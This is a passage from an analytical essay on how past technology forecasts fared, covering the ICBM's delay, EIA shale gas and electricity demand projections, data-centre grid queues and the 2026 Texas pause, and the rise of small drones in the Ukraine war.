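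However, the same proposal predicted that atomic energy might one day propel the missiles. Many experts shared this hope in the late 1940s, but nothing came of it. A reader in 1945 had no good way to tell which of the two combinations would matter. A useful forecast would have required knowing a future bomb's weight, power and completion date. Those numbers became available between 1951 and 1953, and only to the few people with access to secret bomb research. Someone who followed both fields could have forecast the missile's eventual form six to eight years before it entered service, but hardly fourteen years before.

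The missile's date was easier to predict than its design. The 1947 estimate was that it would take at least ten years, and in January 1949 the head of the Air Force's missile branch said that engineers could solve the longest-term problems before 1960 if they had the funding. Atlas arrived on that schedule, though RAND's studies at the time of these forecasts described a winged rocket or a ballistic missile weighing 1.3 million pounds. The dates proved right partly by luck, because by October 1953 the official plan had slipped so far that development would run past 1964, before the new warhead brought the date forward again.

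### Why the programme waited until 1954

This account assumes that the warhead held the missile back, which the historian Edmund Beard disputed. In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), he argued that the United States could have had the missile considerably earlier, and he blamed the delay on Air Force officers' attachment to piloted bombers.

There is good evidence that Air Force officers were attached to the airplane. Air Force Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009) reports that the military spent more than $450 million over four years on two winged cruise missiles, the Snark and the Navaho, and only $26.2 million on the intercontinental ballistic missile. It also quotes General Thomas White, who in 1957 called officers' dedication to the airplane "deeply ingrained" and warned them against a "battleship attitude". Another general remembered "apprehension more than opposition". In 1952, when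 Air Force headquarters learned that the warhead would soon weigh 3,000 pounds instead of 7,000, it still refused to give Atlas top priority.

Gainor accepts that some officers resisted the missile but thinks they delayed it much less than Beard claimed. Until 1950 Truman kept military budgets tight, and the Air Force needed bombers because nothing else could deliver an atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Leaders outside the Air Force had no particular attachment to bombers, yet they also put anti-aircraft missiles ahead of long-range ones. The spending on cruise missiles is weaker evidence of a bias towards piloted bombers than it seems, since the Snark and the Navaho had no pilots. German rocket engineers and the US Navy also favoured winged missiles, which flew lower and slower and so avoided the problem of re-entry.

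In the Soviet Union, the army controlled ballistic missiles, so bomber pilots could not block them. Yet Soviet leaders did not approve their first intercontinental missile, the R-7, until 20 May 1954, six days after the US Air Force gave Atlas top priority. As in the United States, approval followed the arrival of the hydrogen bomb. This comparison is the strongest evidence for Gainor's view, although two countries are a small sample and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for delay, including the upheaval after Stalin's death.

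The R-7 also complicates his argument about weight. Its designers planned for a five- or six-ton warhead because they did not know a light hydrogen bomb was possible, and the missile still flew in 1957. A heavy warhead therefore made an intercontinental missile large, expensive and awkward to launch, but not impossible. The hydrogen bomb's power, which made poor accuracy tolerable, may have mattered more than its low weight.

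Beard's explanation works best for the final year or so. Air Force headquarters approved the slow plan in October 1953, seven months after von Neumann and Teller had described the light bomb to its own advisers. Before then, many of the officers who held Atlas back believed it was a decade away from use, so their resistance was based partly on a forecast.

Forecasts like Bush's may also have helped cause the delay they predicted. In 1964, Time blamed arguments such as his for the wait until 1954. Bush was in a position to have that effect, since he led the boards that coordinated military research from 1946 to 1948. But Gainor found that those boards had little control over the armed services' missile programs, and budget cuts had stopped the Air Force's ballistic missile project in any case.

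## American energy forecasts, from shale gas to data centres

American energy forecasters publish numbers every year, so anyone can look up what they expected, when they changed their minds and how far off they were. Bush's forecast of the missile's future was only a few sentences long, so how wrong he was is harder to settle. Only 31% of the long-range energy forecasts in Mullins's audit succeeded, and the yearly record helps to show why so many fail.

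### The gas forecasts of 2002 to 2006

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, publishes the main official series of forecasts, the Annual Energy Outlook. Each edition has a reference case, which assumes that current laws stay the same, and several alternative cases. In the early 2000s, the EIA expected American gas production to fall behind demand. It expected imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, to make up much of the difference.

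In November 2002 EIA (2002) projected modest LNG imports for 2025, and a year later EIA (2003) more than doubled the figure. EIA's *Long-Run Energy Outlook Examines Impact of Alternative Crude Oil Price Trends* (2004) raised it again, before EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* brought it part of the way back. Over the same four editions the agency cut its projection of domestic production every time. The figures are in trillion cubic feet:

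| Outlook | US gas production in 2025 | LNG imports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| 2004 | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| 2005 | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| Actual | 39 | exports of about 5.5 |

The production figure for 2025 comes from EIA's *The United States set record energy production in 2025, again*. Exports were 15 billion cubic feet a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year (EIA, 2026). The gap between the imports projected in 2004 and the actual exports is about 12 trillion cubic feet, more than half the gas the country used in 2004.

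The forecasts got worse as the boom came closer. The 2003 outlook was 31% too low on production in 2025, and the 2006 outlook was 46% too low. According to EIA's table of past errors, the 2006 outlook was also about 19% too low on production in 2013. The 2010 outlook was 22% too low for that year, even though 2013 was only about three years away.

### How known techniques made shale profitable

Shale is a fine-grained rock that holds gas in tiny, poorly connected pores, so the gas hardly flows. Drillers already had three techniques that could help. Hydraulic fracturing, in commercial use since 1949, pumps water and sand into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and prop the cracks open. Horizontal drilling, which oil companies were using by the 1980s, turns a well sideways so that it runs along a layer of rock. Seismic imaging uses echoes of sound waves to map underground layers, which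 helps drillers keep a well inside the shale and away from faults that could let in water.

Fracturing a vertical well frees gas from only a short stretch of shale, because the well passes straight through the layer. A horizontal well touches far more shale, but without cracks little gas comes out. Horizontal drilling and fracturing therefore multiply each other's effect. In a layer 300 feet thick, a vertical well touches 300 feet of shale, while a horizontal well might run through 6,000 feet, so the operator can crack twenty times as much rock from one well. If better fracturing also doubles the gas from each foot, the well yields forty times as much gas, and its cost rises by much less. These numbers are only illustrative, but an interaction of this kind can make a worthless deposit profitable when no single technique has changed very much.

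Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked on the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth from 1981 and found a cheap way to fracture it in the late 1990s. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and began drilling horizontal wells there on a large scale. Both companies clearly expected to make money from their own shale gas wells, but that is a much narrower expectation than a forecast that national output would double.

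EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the surge after about 2008 to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates. It doesn't mention seismic imaging, so that technique's contribution is harder to judge.

### Why the official projections were so low

In the terms used earlier, shale gas was a misjudged outcome for EIA rather than an unknown unknown. The agency expected production to grow, but its forecast was much too low. In its November 2002 release, it named shale, along with tight sandstone and coal seams, as a source of "unconventional" gas, and expected such sources to provide much of the growth in supply. In the gas chapter of its 2006 outlook, it explained that new technology had made previously uneconomic deposits profitable.

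EIA's projection for unconventional gas hardly changed in these years. The 2003 outlook projected 9.5 trillion cubic feet in 2025, the 2004 outlook projected 9.2, and the 2006 outlook projected 9.5 in 2030. The cuts reflected recent news about conventional gas. In 2003 EIA cited slower growth in the reserves of conventional fields, fewer discoveries and higher costs, and in 2005 hurricanes delayed drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The cuts were sensible responses, but conventional gas turned out not to matter much. The 2006 outlook's projection of total production in 2025 was nearly 18 trillion cubic feet too low, an error almost twice the size of its projection for unconventional gas.

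EIA's treatment of technology explains more. In the reference case, EIA assumed that drilling and production technology would keep improving at its historical rate. It also ran a case with progress 50% faster, which gave total production of 24.4 trillion cubic feet in 2030, and one with progress 50% slower, which gave 18.8 trillion. By 2025, actual production was already 60% above the higher projection. EIA had varied the speed of the historical trend, but even the faster case did not allow for techniques that multiplied each other's effects.

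The agency also had some warning. When EIA evaluated its record in 2002, it found that earlier outlooks had mostly assumed much slower technological progress than occurred, and that estimates of gas resources had kept rising. This gave EIA a base rate for its errors, which correctly suggested that it would underestimate both again. It nevertheless went on to lower its production forecasts for three editions in a row.

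In *What Can History Teach Us?*, published the same year, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed past forecasts of American energy use in 2000. They found that forecasters working between 1950 and 1980 had underestimated both their own uncertainty and the importance of surprises that their models left out. Most of the forecasts were too high. A key reason was that forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s. EIA's error on gas was in the opposite direction, but its range of cases was too narrow in the way Craig and colleagues described.

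EIA replies to such criticism that its projections describe what could happen under stated assumptions, not what will happen. Koomey similarly says, in an article from Berkeley Lab, the government laboratory in California where he worked, that forecasts are useful for showing people the consequences of their choices. That is fair, but a range of cases is a poor guide to choices if the outcome lies far outside all of them. The 2006 outlook counted on two LNG import terminals then under construction, at Freeport in Texas and Cameron Parish in Louisiana, but both sites now export gas.

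### How the gas error spread

EIA uses a single model that links gas, coal, oil and electricity, as critics of one-technology forecasts recommend. In the 2006 outlook, these links carried a mistake about gas prices into the coal forecast. The outlook projected expensive gas, so power companies in the model chose coal, whose share of electricity rose from 50% in 2004 to 57% in 2030, with 174 gigawatts of new coal plants. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Instead, cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations, and coal use fell faster than EIA had projected. Similar drilling methods also worked for oil. The 2006 outlook projected that net imports would supply 60% of the United States' petroleum in 2025, but the country became a net exporter.

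When a model includes interactions between fuels, a badly wrong number for one fuel can spoil its forecasts for several others.

Electricity prices still stayed close to the projections or slightly below them. EIA explains in its retrospective that cheaper gas and renewable power offset increases in other costs. The price forecast held up partly because errors cancelled out, so the outlooks could have been used for electricity prices without much harm, but not for planning a coal mine.

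People continued to misjudge shale in both directions after the boom had begun. Resilience's *2016 Shale Gas Reality Check* (2016) reports the earth scientist David Hughes's argument that EIA was overstating future shale production. He worked region by region, and some of the forecasts he criticised run to 2040, so parts of his case are still unsettled. But total production later broke records, and in some years it exceeded even what EIA had projected assuming unusually plentiful gas and oil.

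### Electricity demand after 2022

In 2006 EIA also expected the United States to use 5,208 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 40% more than in 2004. Demand instead stayed relatively flat for two decades, according to *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025). By 2022 utilities had stopped expecting much growth.

Utilities and grid operators file forecasts of peak demand, the highest demand they must be able to meet at any one time, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds these up each year. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Utility Dive (2024), and the last from Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*:

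| Year of forecast | Expected growth in US peak demand over five years |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 23 GW |
| 2023 | 39 GW |
| 2024 | 67 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

In 2024 Grid Strategies reviewed newer planning documents and thought they could add another 61 gigawatts to that year's total. Even the corrected total was well below the one utilities gave a year later. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Latitude Media that he remembered thinking of the 2023 forecast as "huge" (*One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*, 2025).

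Forecasters were wrong to extend the trend of twenty years of flat demand. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, account for about 55% of the growth in the 2025 forecast, and other large new customers account for most of the rest. AI is responsible for only part of the data centres' share, since some of them store files or mine cryptocurrency instead. Wilson and Meyer point out that forecasters have little history to work from, because many of these facilities are new types and the technology inside them keeps changing.

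These revisions show that forecasters changed their minds, but nobody can measure their errors yet because the 2022 forecast runs to 2027 and the 2025 forecast to 2030. The later forecast may be the less accurate of the two. Wilson and colleagues themselves think that utilities' forecast of roughly 90 gigawatts of data-centre demand in 2030 is about 25 gigawatts too high.

A rough calculation supports their doubts. In S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*, its forecasting group 451 Research expects American data centres to use 728 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2030, up from 366 in 2025. The extra 362 terawatt-hours, spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, average about 41 gigawatts. If utilities are right about 90 gigawatts of new peak demand, the new data centres would on average draw less than half of their peak, which seems low for buildings that run day and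 night. If the new peak demand were 65 gigawatts, they would draw a more believable 63% of it on average. However, the two forecasts may cover different things, and even the S&P figure for 2025 was a forecast.

All of these forecasts look only five years ahead, so any effect AI had on them appeared within five years. That is some evidence against the idea that interactions mainly upset long-range predictions. The 2006 outlook was a long-range forecast, and its total for 2025 was too high, but EIA did expect growing computer use to help drive demand.

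### Why connection queues overstate demand

A company that wants to connect a large data center must first ask the local utility or grid operator, and the requests form a queue. The length of the queue is a poor forecast of demand, though journalists and politicians often quote it as one. S&P Global (2025) reports that American Electric Power, a utility whose territory includes parts of Virginia and Texas, had 190 gigawatts of requests in its queue. Customers had made financial commitments for only 24 gigawatts by 2030, about an eighth of the amount requested, and the company based its forecast on those commitments.

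Texas has the most extreme queue. By August 2026, large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, and about 90% of this was for data centres. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, counts more than 1,800 projects. The state's record demand, set on 22 July 2026, was 91 gigawatts. The Texas queue and the national forecast cannot both be accurate predictions of demand, because the queue alone is nearly three times the growth that utilities forecast for the whole country by 2030.

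Joining the queue for a grid connection has cost little compared with building a data centre, so a developer who has not chosen a site can request power in several places and build in one. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, a 2025 Texas law now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. Kern also quotes Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

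Draft rules would make speculation even more expensive. A large project that withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit after costs, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers and some legislators have objected, and the commission may soften the rule, partly because the state also wants doubtful projects to leave the queue.

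### The Texas pause

Some of the demand is real, and it has begun to meet resistance. On 3 August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project in the queue. The information he wanted included each project's owners, financing, and use of power and water (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, a study to determine how much power each project in a first group could have. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

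The environmental agency resumed its normal reviews in November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, but that decision did not reopen the grid. ERCOT planned to finish the audit on 10 December and present it to the commission a week later. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered the audit by 3 December, but only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers.

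AI raises demand for electricity, but electricity supply and the politics around it limit how fast companies can expand AI. S&P Global reports doubts that technology companies and utilities can connect so much new demand within five years. Someone who forecasts AI only from its past growth would miss this limit, as would someone who forecasts electricity demand by assuming that AI companies can carry out their plans.

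The pause may also change the forecasts. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that officials expected the pause to affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast. The huge queue had helped to alarm the public and the governor, the governor stopped new connections, and ERCOT then had less reason to expect the demand. An exaggerated forecast of growth may have helped to slow that growth, much as Bush's pessimism about missiles may have helped to delay them.

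Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power. The pause may not cover data centres that do this without connecting to ERCOT, and it excludes about 50 Texas counties that other grids serve. Kern finds that the projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer already signed up. One is a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without the grid, and several others burn gas. The shale boom that EIA misjudged in 2006 has made it much easier for developers to choose generating their own power from gas than it would have been if gas were expensive and imported, as the old forecasts predicted.

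### The internet and the coal pile, 1999

The idea that computers would transform electricity demand had appeared well before 2022. On 31 May 1999 Forbes ran an article headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the technology analyst Mark Mills. They claimed that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and Mills's argument about it with Lovins, an energy researcher.

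The article drew on a longer report by Mills, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, in which he estimated that the internet used about 8% of American electricity in 1998 and the whole "digital economy" 13%. He expected the digital economy's share to reach half within a decade. According to RMI, the institute Lovins helped to found, a group funded by the coal industry had commissioned the work. The funding is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

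Jonathan Koomey, who later co-wrote the 2002 review of energy forecasts, did check Mills's assumptions. In *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through them one at a time and replaced them with measured data where they could. Some of Mills's figures were more than ten times too high. The corrections cut his estimate of the internet's share of US electricity from 8% to roughly 1%. Mills repeated his case to Congress in February 2000, and Koomey published a point-by-point rebuttal of the testimony that August.

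A large part of the mistake was therefore in the estimate of the internet's share at the time of the forecast. RMI takes the forecast of one half to refer to the internet alone, which implies that the share would have grown about sixfold, from 8% to 50%. The same growth from 1% would have given about 6%.

The growth was doubtful too. The electricity that computing uses is the amount of data people handle multiplied by the electricity each unit of data takes:

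$$E = D \times e$$

If data traffic $D$ doubles and the energy used per unit of data $e$ halves, total energy use $E$ stays the same. Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, makes the general point that whether growth in data traffic raises energy use depends on how fast efficiency improves. Huber and Mills's 1999 article put $e$ at a pound of coal for every two megabytes. At that rate, sending a four-gigabyte film would now take a ton of coal. Huber and Mills were right that $D$ would grow enormously, but they badly underestimated how fast $e$ would fall.

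In 1995, researchers at Berkeley Lab forecast how much electricity office equipment in US commercial buildings would use, by counting the machines and measuring what each one used. When they measured the result around 2000, all the office equipment in the country used about 2% of US electricity. For the items they could compare, the forecast was within 15%. The main difference was that more people left their computers and printers on at night than the researchers had expected. The method gave a good five-year forecast, whether or not the technologies interacted.

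Mills's decade ended in about 2008, when computers used far less than half of the country's electricity. If other uses had held steady while the digital share rose from 13% to 50%, total consumption would have grown by 74%, but it grew far less. Even in 2025, well into the AI boom, 451 Research's figure of 366 terawatt-hours for data centres is only about a tenth of what the country used in 2004. Mills still had defenders. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, asked whether he had been a prophet, given how many electronic devices had spread through homes and offices. But Mills had made a much stronger claim than that more devices would use more power.

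Huber and Mills considered two technologies together, as critics of one-technology forecasts recommend, and predicted that computing would have a large effect on electricity use. The effect did not come when they predicted and was nowhere near as large. Anyone who cited their failed forecast to dismiss later warnings about computers and electricity would have been right for about twenty years, but would then have struggled to explain the forecasts of 2023.

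## Small drones in the war in Ukraine

In the years after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies came to rely on small, cheap drones to watch the front line, direct artillery and attack soldiers and vehicles. The American officials who wrote about drones a decade before the invasion knew about nearly all the technologies involved, but they mostly expected too little from them, whereas Huber and Mills had expected too much from the combination of computers and electricity.

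### Official forecasts from 2012 and 2013

The US Department of Defense released its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2014), which covers the years to 2038, on 23 December 2013 (Garamone, 2013, *DOD looks 25 years ahead in unmanned vehicle roadmap*). Its planners expected the number of American military drones, and the money for them, to rise until 2015 and then fall. They planned to spend $4.8 billion on unmanned aircraft in 2015 and $4.2 billion in 2017. They thought new development would probably go into "smaller numbers of higher end platforms" that could survive against stronger air defences.

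The planners considered small drones. AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014) reported that the armed services already had 7,332 Ravens, reconnaissance drones that soldiers launch by hand. The planners also cited an industry forecast that world spending on drones would almost double in ten years, and concluded that most buyers would be outside the Pentagon. According to Airforce Technology, they also proposed a network, or swarm, of unmanned systems working together.

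To show how such systems might work, the planners imagined a crisis in 2020 with a hostile country called Norachi. The American side has drones in the air, on the ground and under water. Norachi has submarines, fighter aircraft, air-defence missiles and sophisticated jammers, but its listed forces include no drones. A page earlier, the planners had written that enemy drones would pose new low-altitude threats that American forces would have to counter.

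A roadmap is partly a plan and not purely a forecast. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued to a Senate committee in November 2015 that defence budgets also amount to predictions about which weapons will be useful (Scharre, 2015, in *Future of Warfare*). By that standard the Pentagon predicted poorly, since it had nearly 11,000 drones in 2015 and now plans to field more than 300,000.

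In 2012, US intelligence analysts published a forecast for 2030. They expected precision weapons to spread widely among states and armed groups, because satellite images and navigation data were on sale to almost anyone. In a separate chapter they discussed cheap drones with cameras, which they thought could help farmers and inspect power lines. They suggested that drones could also play larger roles in conflict by monitoring wars, enforcing no-fly zones and surveying borders. In the same passage, ten years before the invasion, they raised the possibility that terrorists would use civilian drones to deliver explosives, but they did not describe two large armies buying armed civilian drones in bulk.

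### Forecasts that came closer

In November 2014, Frank Kendall, the under secretary of defense who had approved the roadmap, asked a Pentagon advisory board to compare small numbers of complex systems with the opposite approach, large numbers of simple, disposable ones. *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) reports this request. It also quotes Robert Work, who wrote in January 2014, before he became deputy secretary of defense, about saturating an enemy's defences with huge numbers of small robots.

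One objection was that slow drones without stealth are easy to shoot down. The Cyber Defense Review quotes this objection alongside an answer from Work and his co-author Brimley, which was that an attacker can afford to lose cheap drones if there are enough of them. If a defence can stop $D$ drones in one attack and the attacker sends $N$, the number that get through is

$$\max(0,\; N - D)$$

If a defence can stop 20 drones, an attack by 20 achieves nothing, but an attack by 40 gets 20 through. When a fall in price lets an army buy twice as many drones, their effect can therefore far more than double. Davis (2025) uses more elaborate models of this kind in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* to explain what happened in Ukraine.

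Scharre's forecast centred on large numbers of cheap drones. Between 2001 and 2008 the basic budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation, yet the country ended up with 10% fewer ships and 20% fewer aircraft because each one cost so much more. Scharre (2014), in *Report Preview*, suggested that low-cost drones could reverse this trend. In The National Interest's *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*, he added that American ships and aircraft would run out of missiles against enough attackers. His full report, *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014), noted that much of the technology would be widely available, so the United States could not count on being the only country to have it. The following March, CNAS (2015) predicted that swarms would appeal most to forces without the US military's institutional and cultural resistance to them.

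These forecasts were right about low cost, large numbers and commercial technology, but less accurate about swarms. Scharre used "swarm" to mean a group of drones that adjust to one another, not just a large number of them. He thought armies would need this coordination because giving every cheap drone its own remote pilot would take too many people. But Ukraine and Russia trained large numbers of pilots. CNAS (2024) found that drones in Ukraine had worked "in stacks rather than swarms", meaning that people coordinated different types over the same area. Scharre's assumption about staffing suited a peacetime American force better than a country fighting for survival. He gave no date for swarms, so that part of the forecast may still come true.

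T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the Pentagon's National Defense University, made the closest forecast. In *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, Hammes (2016) argued that robotics, AI, materials, explosives and 3D printing were all improving and could together change how people fight. He expected weapons based on commercial quadcopters (small drones with four rotors). He also expected drones to favour the defender, much as guns did between 1863 and 1917. Armies in that period could cheaply kill anyone who moved above ground, as has been broadly true along much of the front line in Ukraine.

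Hammes was wrong about how factories would make the drones. Researchers had 3D-printed a drone in a day, and he expected printers to become up to 100 times faster. From this he calculated that a small factory with 100 printers could make 10,000 drones a day. Ukraine's national target for 2024 was one million drones, about 2,700 a day, and its manufacturers relied heavily on ordinary mass-produced parts. Hammes also thought that drones would soon find their own targets, so jamming would not affect them and an army could launch thousands at once, but ten years later most drones at the front still had a human pilot.

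Others predicted the general trend but not the details. Jeffers (2015), in a paper for a military fellowship at Duke University, wrote that cheap and ubiquitous robots would challenge American dominance on land over the next century. In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), an Asia Times columnist recalls predicting the rise of drones in 2013 from two facts, that AI keeps improving and that machines are generally cheaper than people. Those facts support the general prediction, but they don't show when it would come true or why quadcopters would be used rather than some other robot. He admits that the next stage is harder to foresee.

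### How consumer technologies combined

Langan Riekhof and Lin accurately classify the armed hobby drone as a novel application, but their classification doesn't explain why the new use became practical when it did.

A quadcopter is unstable without constant correction. Motion sensors detect each tilt, and software adjusts the four motors many times a second, so a beginner can keep the aircraft steady. Phone makers bought similar sensors and small cameras in enormous quantities, which made them cheap. Better batteries let small electric motors lift a camera long enough to be useful. By 2022 manufacturers, mostly in China, were making complete drones and spare parts for customers around the world. To show how much civilian demand mattered, Scharre told the Senate committee that the world was investing about $3.8 trillion a year in information technology, roughly twice what all its governments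 spent on their armed forces.

The combination was useful in Ukraine even when the drone carried no weapon. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe ordinary photography drones doing live reconnaissance and spotting for artillery. A gun crew that can see where its shells land wastes fewer of them, so a cheap camera makes an old, unmodified gun more effective. Satellite internet let units share what they saw with people far from the front. Small drones carrying explosives let infantry make precise strikes that had previously required aircraft or expensive missiles.

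Wartime demand was the last factor. Governments and volunteers bought far more drones than hobbyists would have, and manufacturers could change a design as soon as soldiers reported a problem. A forecaster in 2012 could have forecast the prices of cameras, sensors and batteries about right by extending their trends, as Farmer and Lafond did for other technologies. But those trends gave no indication that two industrial countries would fight a war in which both were short of other ways to hit targets precisely.

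### Numbers of drones and casualties

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then set a target of one million drones for 2024. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites both figures. At the 2023 rate, Ukraine would have lost as many drones in about three weeks as the US military had Ravens in 2013. More recent estimates put the number of remote-controlled drones launched in Ukraine at about 200,000 a month.

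These figures measure different things, so they show rapid growth but not its exact size. Losses include drones that crash or lose their signal. Zelenskyy's million was a target, and he had reason to choose an impressive one while he was asking allies for money and weapons.

The share of casualties that drones cause is even less certain. Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers often attribute most casualties to drones, but both benefit if people believe this, and outsiders can't easily check. The share also depends on whether soldiers hit by a shell after a drone found them are counted as drone or artillery casualties.

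### Jamming, cables and autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on radio to carry the pilot's commands to it and the camera's picture back. Both armies therefore jammed radio signals, and the next developments were attempts to get around the jamming.

Forecasters had expected this contest. *The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014) described two imaginary adversaries who keep countering each other's innovations. In his Senate testimony, Scharre listed six contests that would shape future wars, including one between protecting networks and degrading them. Hammes went further and predicted that autonomy would defeat jamming.

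One of the first widely used answers to jamming was a cable. By 2024 Russian units were flying drones that unwound a thin optical fibre behind them, and Ukrainian units adopted the same method. The fibre carries both the commands and the picture, so there is no radio link to jam. Armies had steered anti-tank missiles by wire for decades. But a cable adds weight and can snag or break, so it became attractive for drones only after jamming had made radio unreliable along much of the front.

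Cables made autonomy less urgent, but they had drawbacks, so developers kept working on software that could keep a drone on course when its pilot lost contact. Someone forecasting in 2015 could reasonably have expected jamming, followed by some method of control that did not use radio. To predict which method would come first and how long it would be enough, they would have needed to know how heavily each side would jam and what each could buy quickly.

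A forecast of several such steps is a joint probability. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of naming each response correctly, given that all the earlier ones were right. The chance of getting three in a row is then

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.22$$

and for five in a row it is about 8%. The 60% is only illustrative, and it may be too generous, because each side is deliberately looking for a response that the other has not prepared for. Shale does not change its properties to defeat the people drilling it, but an enemy who learns what a new weapon can do will try to make it useless. Davis uses the term "Red Queen effect" for this kind of competition, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay where she is.

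### How autonomous the drones are

Public discussion often treats any drone with AI as an autonomous weapon, but a person can have very different amounts of control:

- Remotely piloted: a person steers the drone throughout, by radio or cable.
- Partly autonomous: software does some of the work, such as navigation, while a person still chooses or approves the target.
- Fully autonomous: the weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing or approving each one.

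The 200,000 drones launched each month are remote-controlled, but there is good evidence that partly autonomous ones are also in use. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes small groups that use software from the American company Swarmer. The drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when, with a human operator still involved. Ukrainian forces had used them for most of a year. The article calls such swarms a "battlefield staple", which is hard to reconcile with the word "experiments" in its title. These groups have some of the coordination that Scharre expected, but they are much smaller than the 50-drone sides in the mock battle that American naval researchers were working towards in 2015.

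The strongest claims about autonomy come from people who sell it. Noahpinion's *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* quotes Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who says a soldier can now mark an area on a smartphone and leave the drone to fly there, find the enemy, bomb them and return. If nobody approves the strike, this is full autonomy by the definition above. But his description does not show how many soldiers have such drones or how often they use them this way. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is another prominent advocate, and Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* notes that he has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine.

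As of late 2026, software probably controls a growing part of some attacks. It is much less clear whether fully autonomous attacks are routine. An outside observer would struggle to tell, because the same drone might be able to attack with or without a person's approval.

### Whether drones transformed the war

Analysts disagree about how much difference small drones made. In early 2024 CNAS described drone warfare in Ukraine as an evolution rather than a revolution. Russia entered the war with a reasonable stock of military drones, and by then it had so many surveillance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes did not shoot them down, because Russia would only replace them. Those drones let Russian forces see and strike further behind the front. Artillery observers did a similar job from balloons and aeroplanes a century earlier, so this part of the war fits well with the view that drones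 extended artillery and reconnaissance.

A more sceptical article in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, treats many of the apparent changes as temporary adaptations. It notes that Ukraine's growing production and use of drones did not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Russia acquired its own drones and continued to rely on high-casualty infantry assaults supported by missiles. Both governments also moved towards central control of their drone units, and Ukraine created a separate organisation, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The creation of this organisation could equally support the opposite view, because a country does not usually set up a new part of its armed forces for something it considers temporary.

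Davis, writing for the same college's press, reaches the opposite conclusion, that cheap drones have transformed the character of war. He argues that drones make it dangerous to gather troops in one place, as armies have traditionally done before an attack. He also expects production to keep accelerating, partly because of Jevons's paradox, in which making something cheaper or more efficient increases its total consumption.

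Much of the disagreement comes from judging drones by different tests. A weapon can change how soldiers fight without helping either side to win, especially if both sides have it. Scharre gave the Senate the example of machine guns. Britain had them in its African conquests and its opponents did not, but at the Somme in 1916 both sides had them, and about 20,000 British soldiers died in a single day. The lack of a decisive advantage in Ukraine is therefore good evidence against claims that drones win wars, but weak evidence against the claim that they changed the fighting. A stalemate is roughly what one would expect from the stronger defence that Hammes had predicted.

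Drones have affected other wars too. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention the multi-drone attacks on Red Sea shipping by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to Noema, cheap Iranian drones did the most damage to vital infrastructure in the Gulf states at the height of the war with Iran. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2025), a later CNAS report, describes drones as an unavoidable threat to American forces in any likely future conflict and explains that cheap drones have ended the United States' near monopoly on precision strikes. Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026), published at West Point, likewise states that drone-dominated battlefields "are not future concepts", but cautions that innovation is not the same as advantage.

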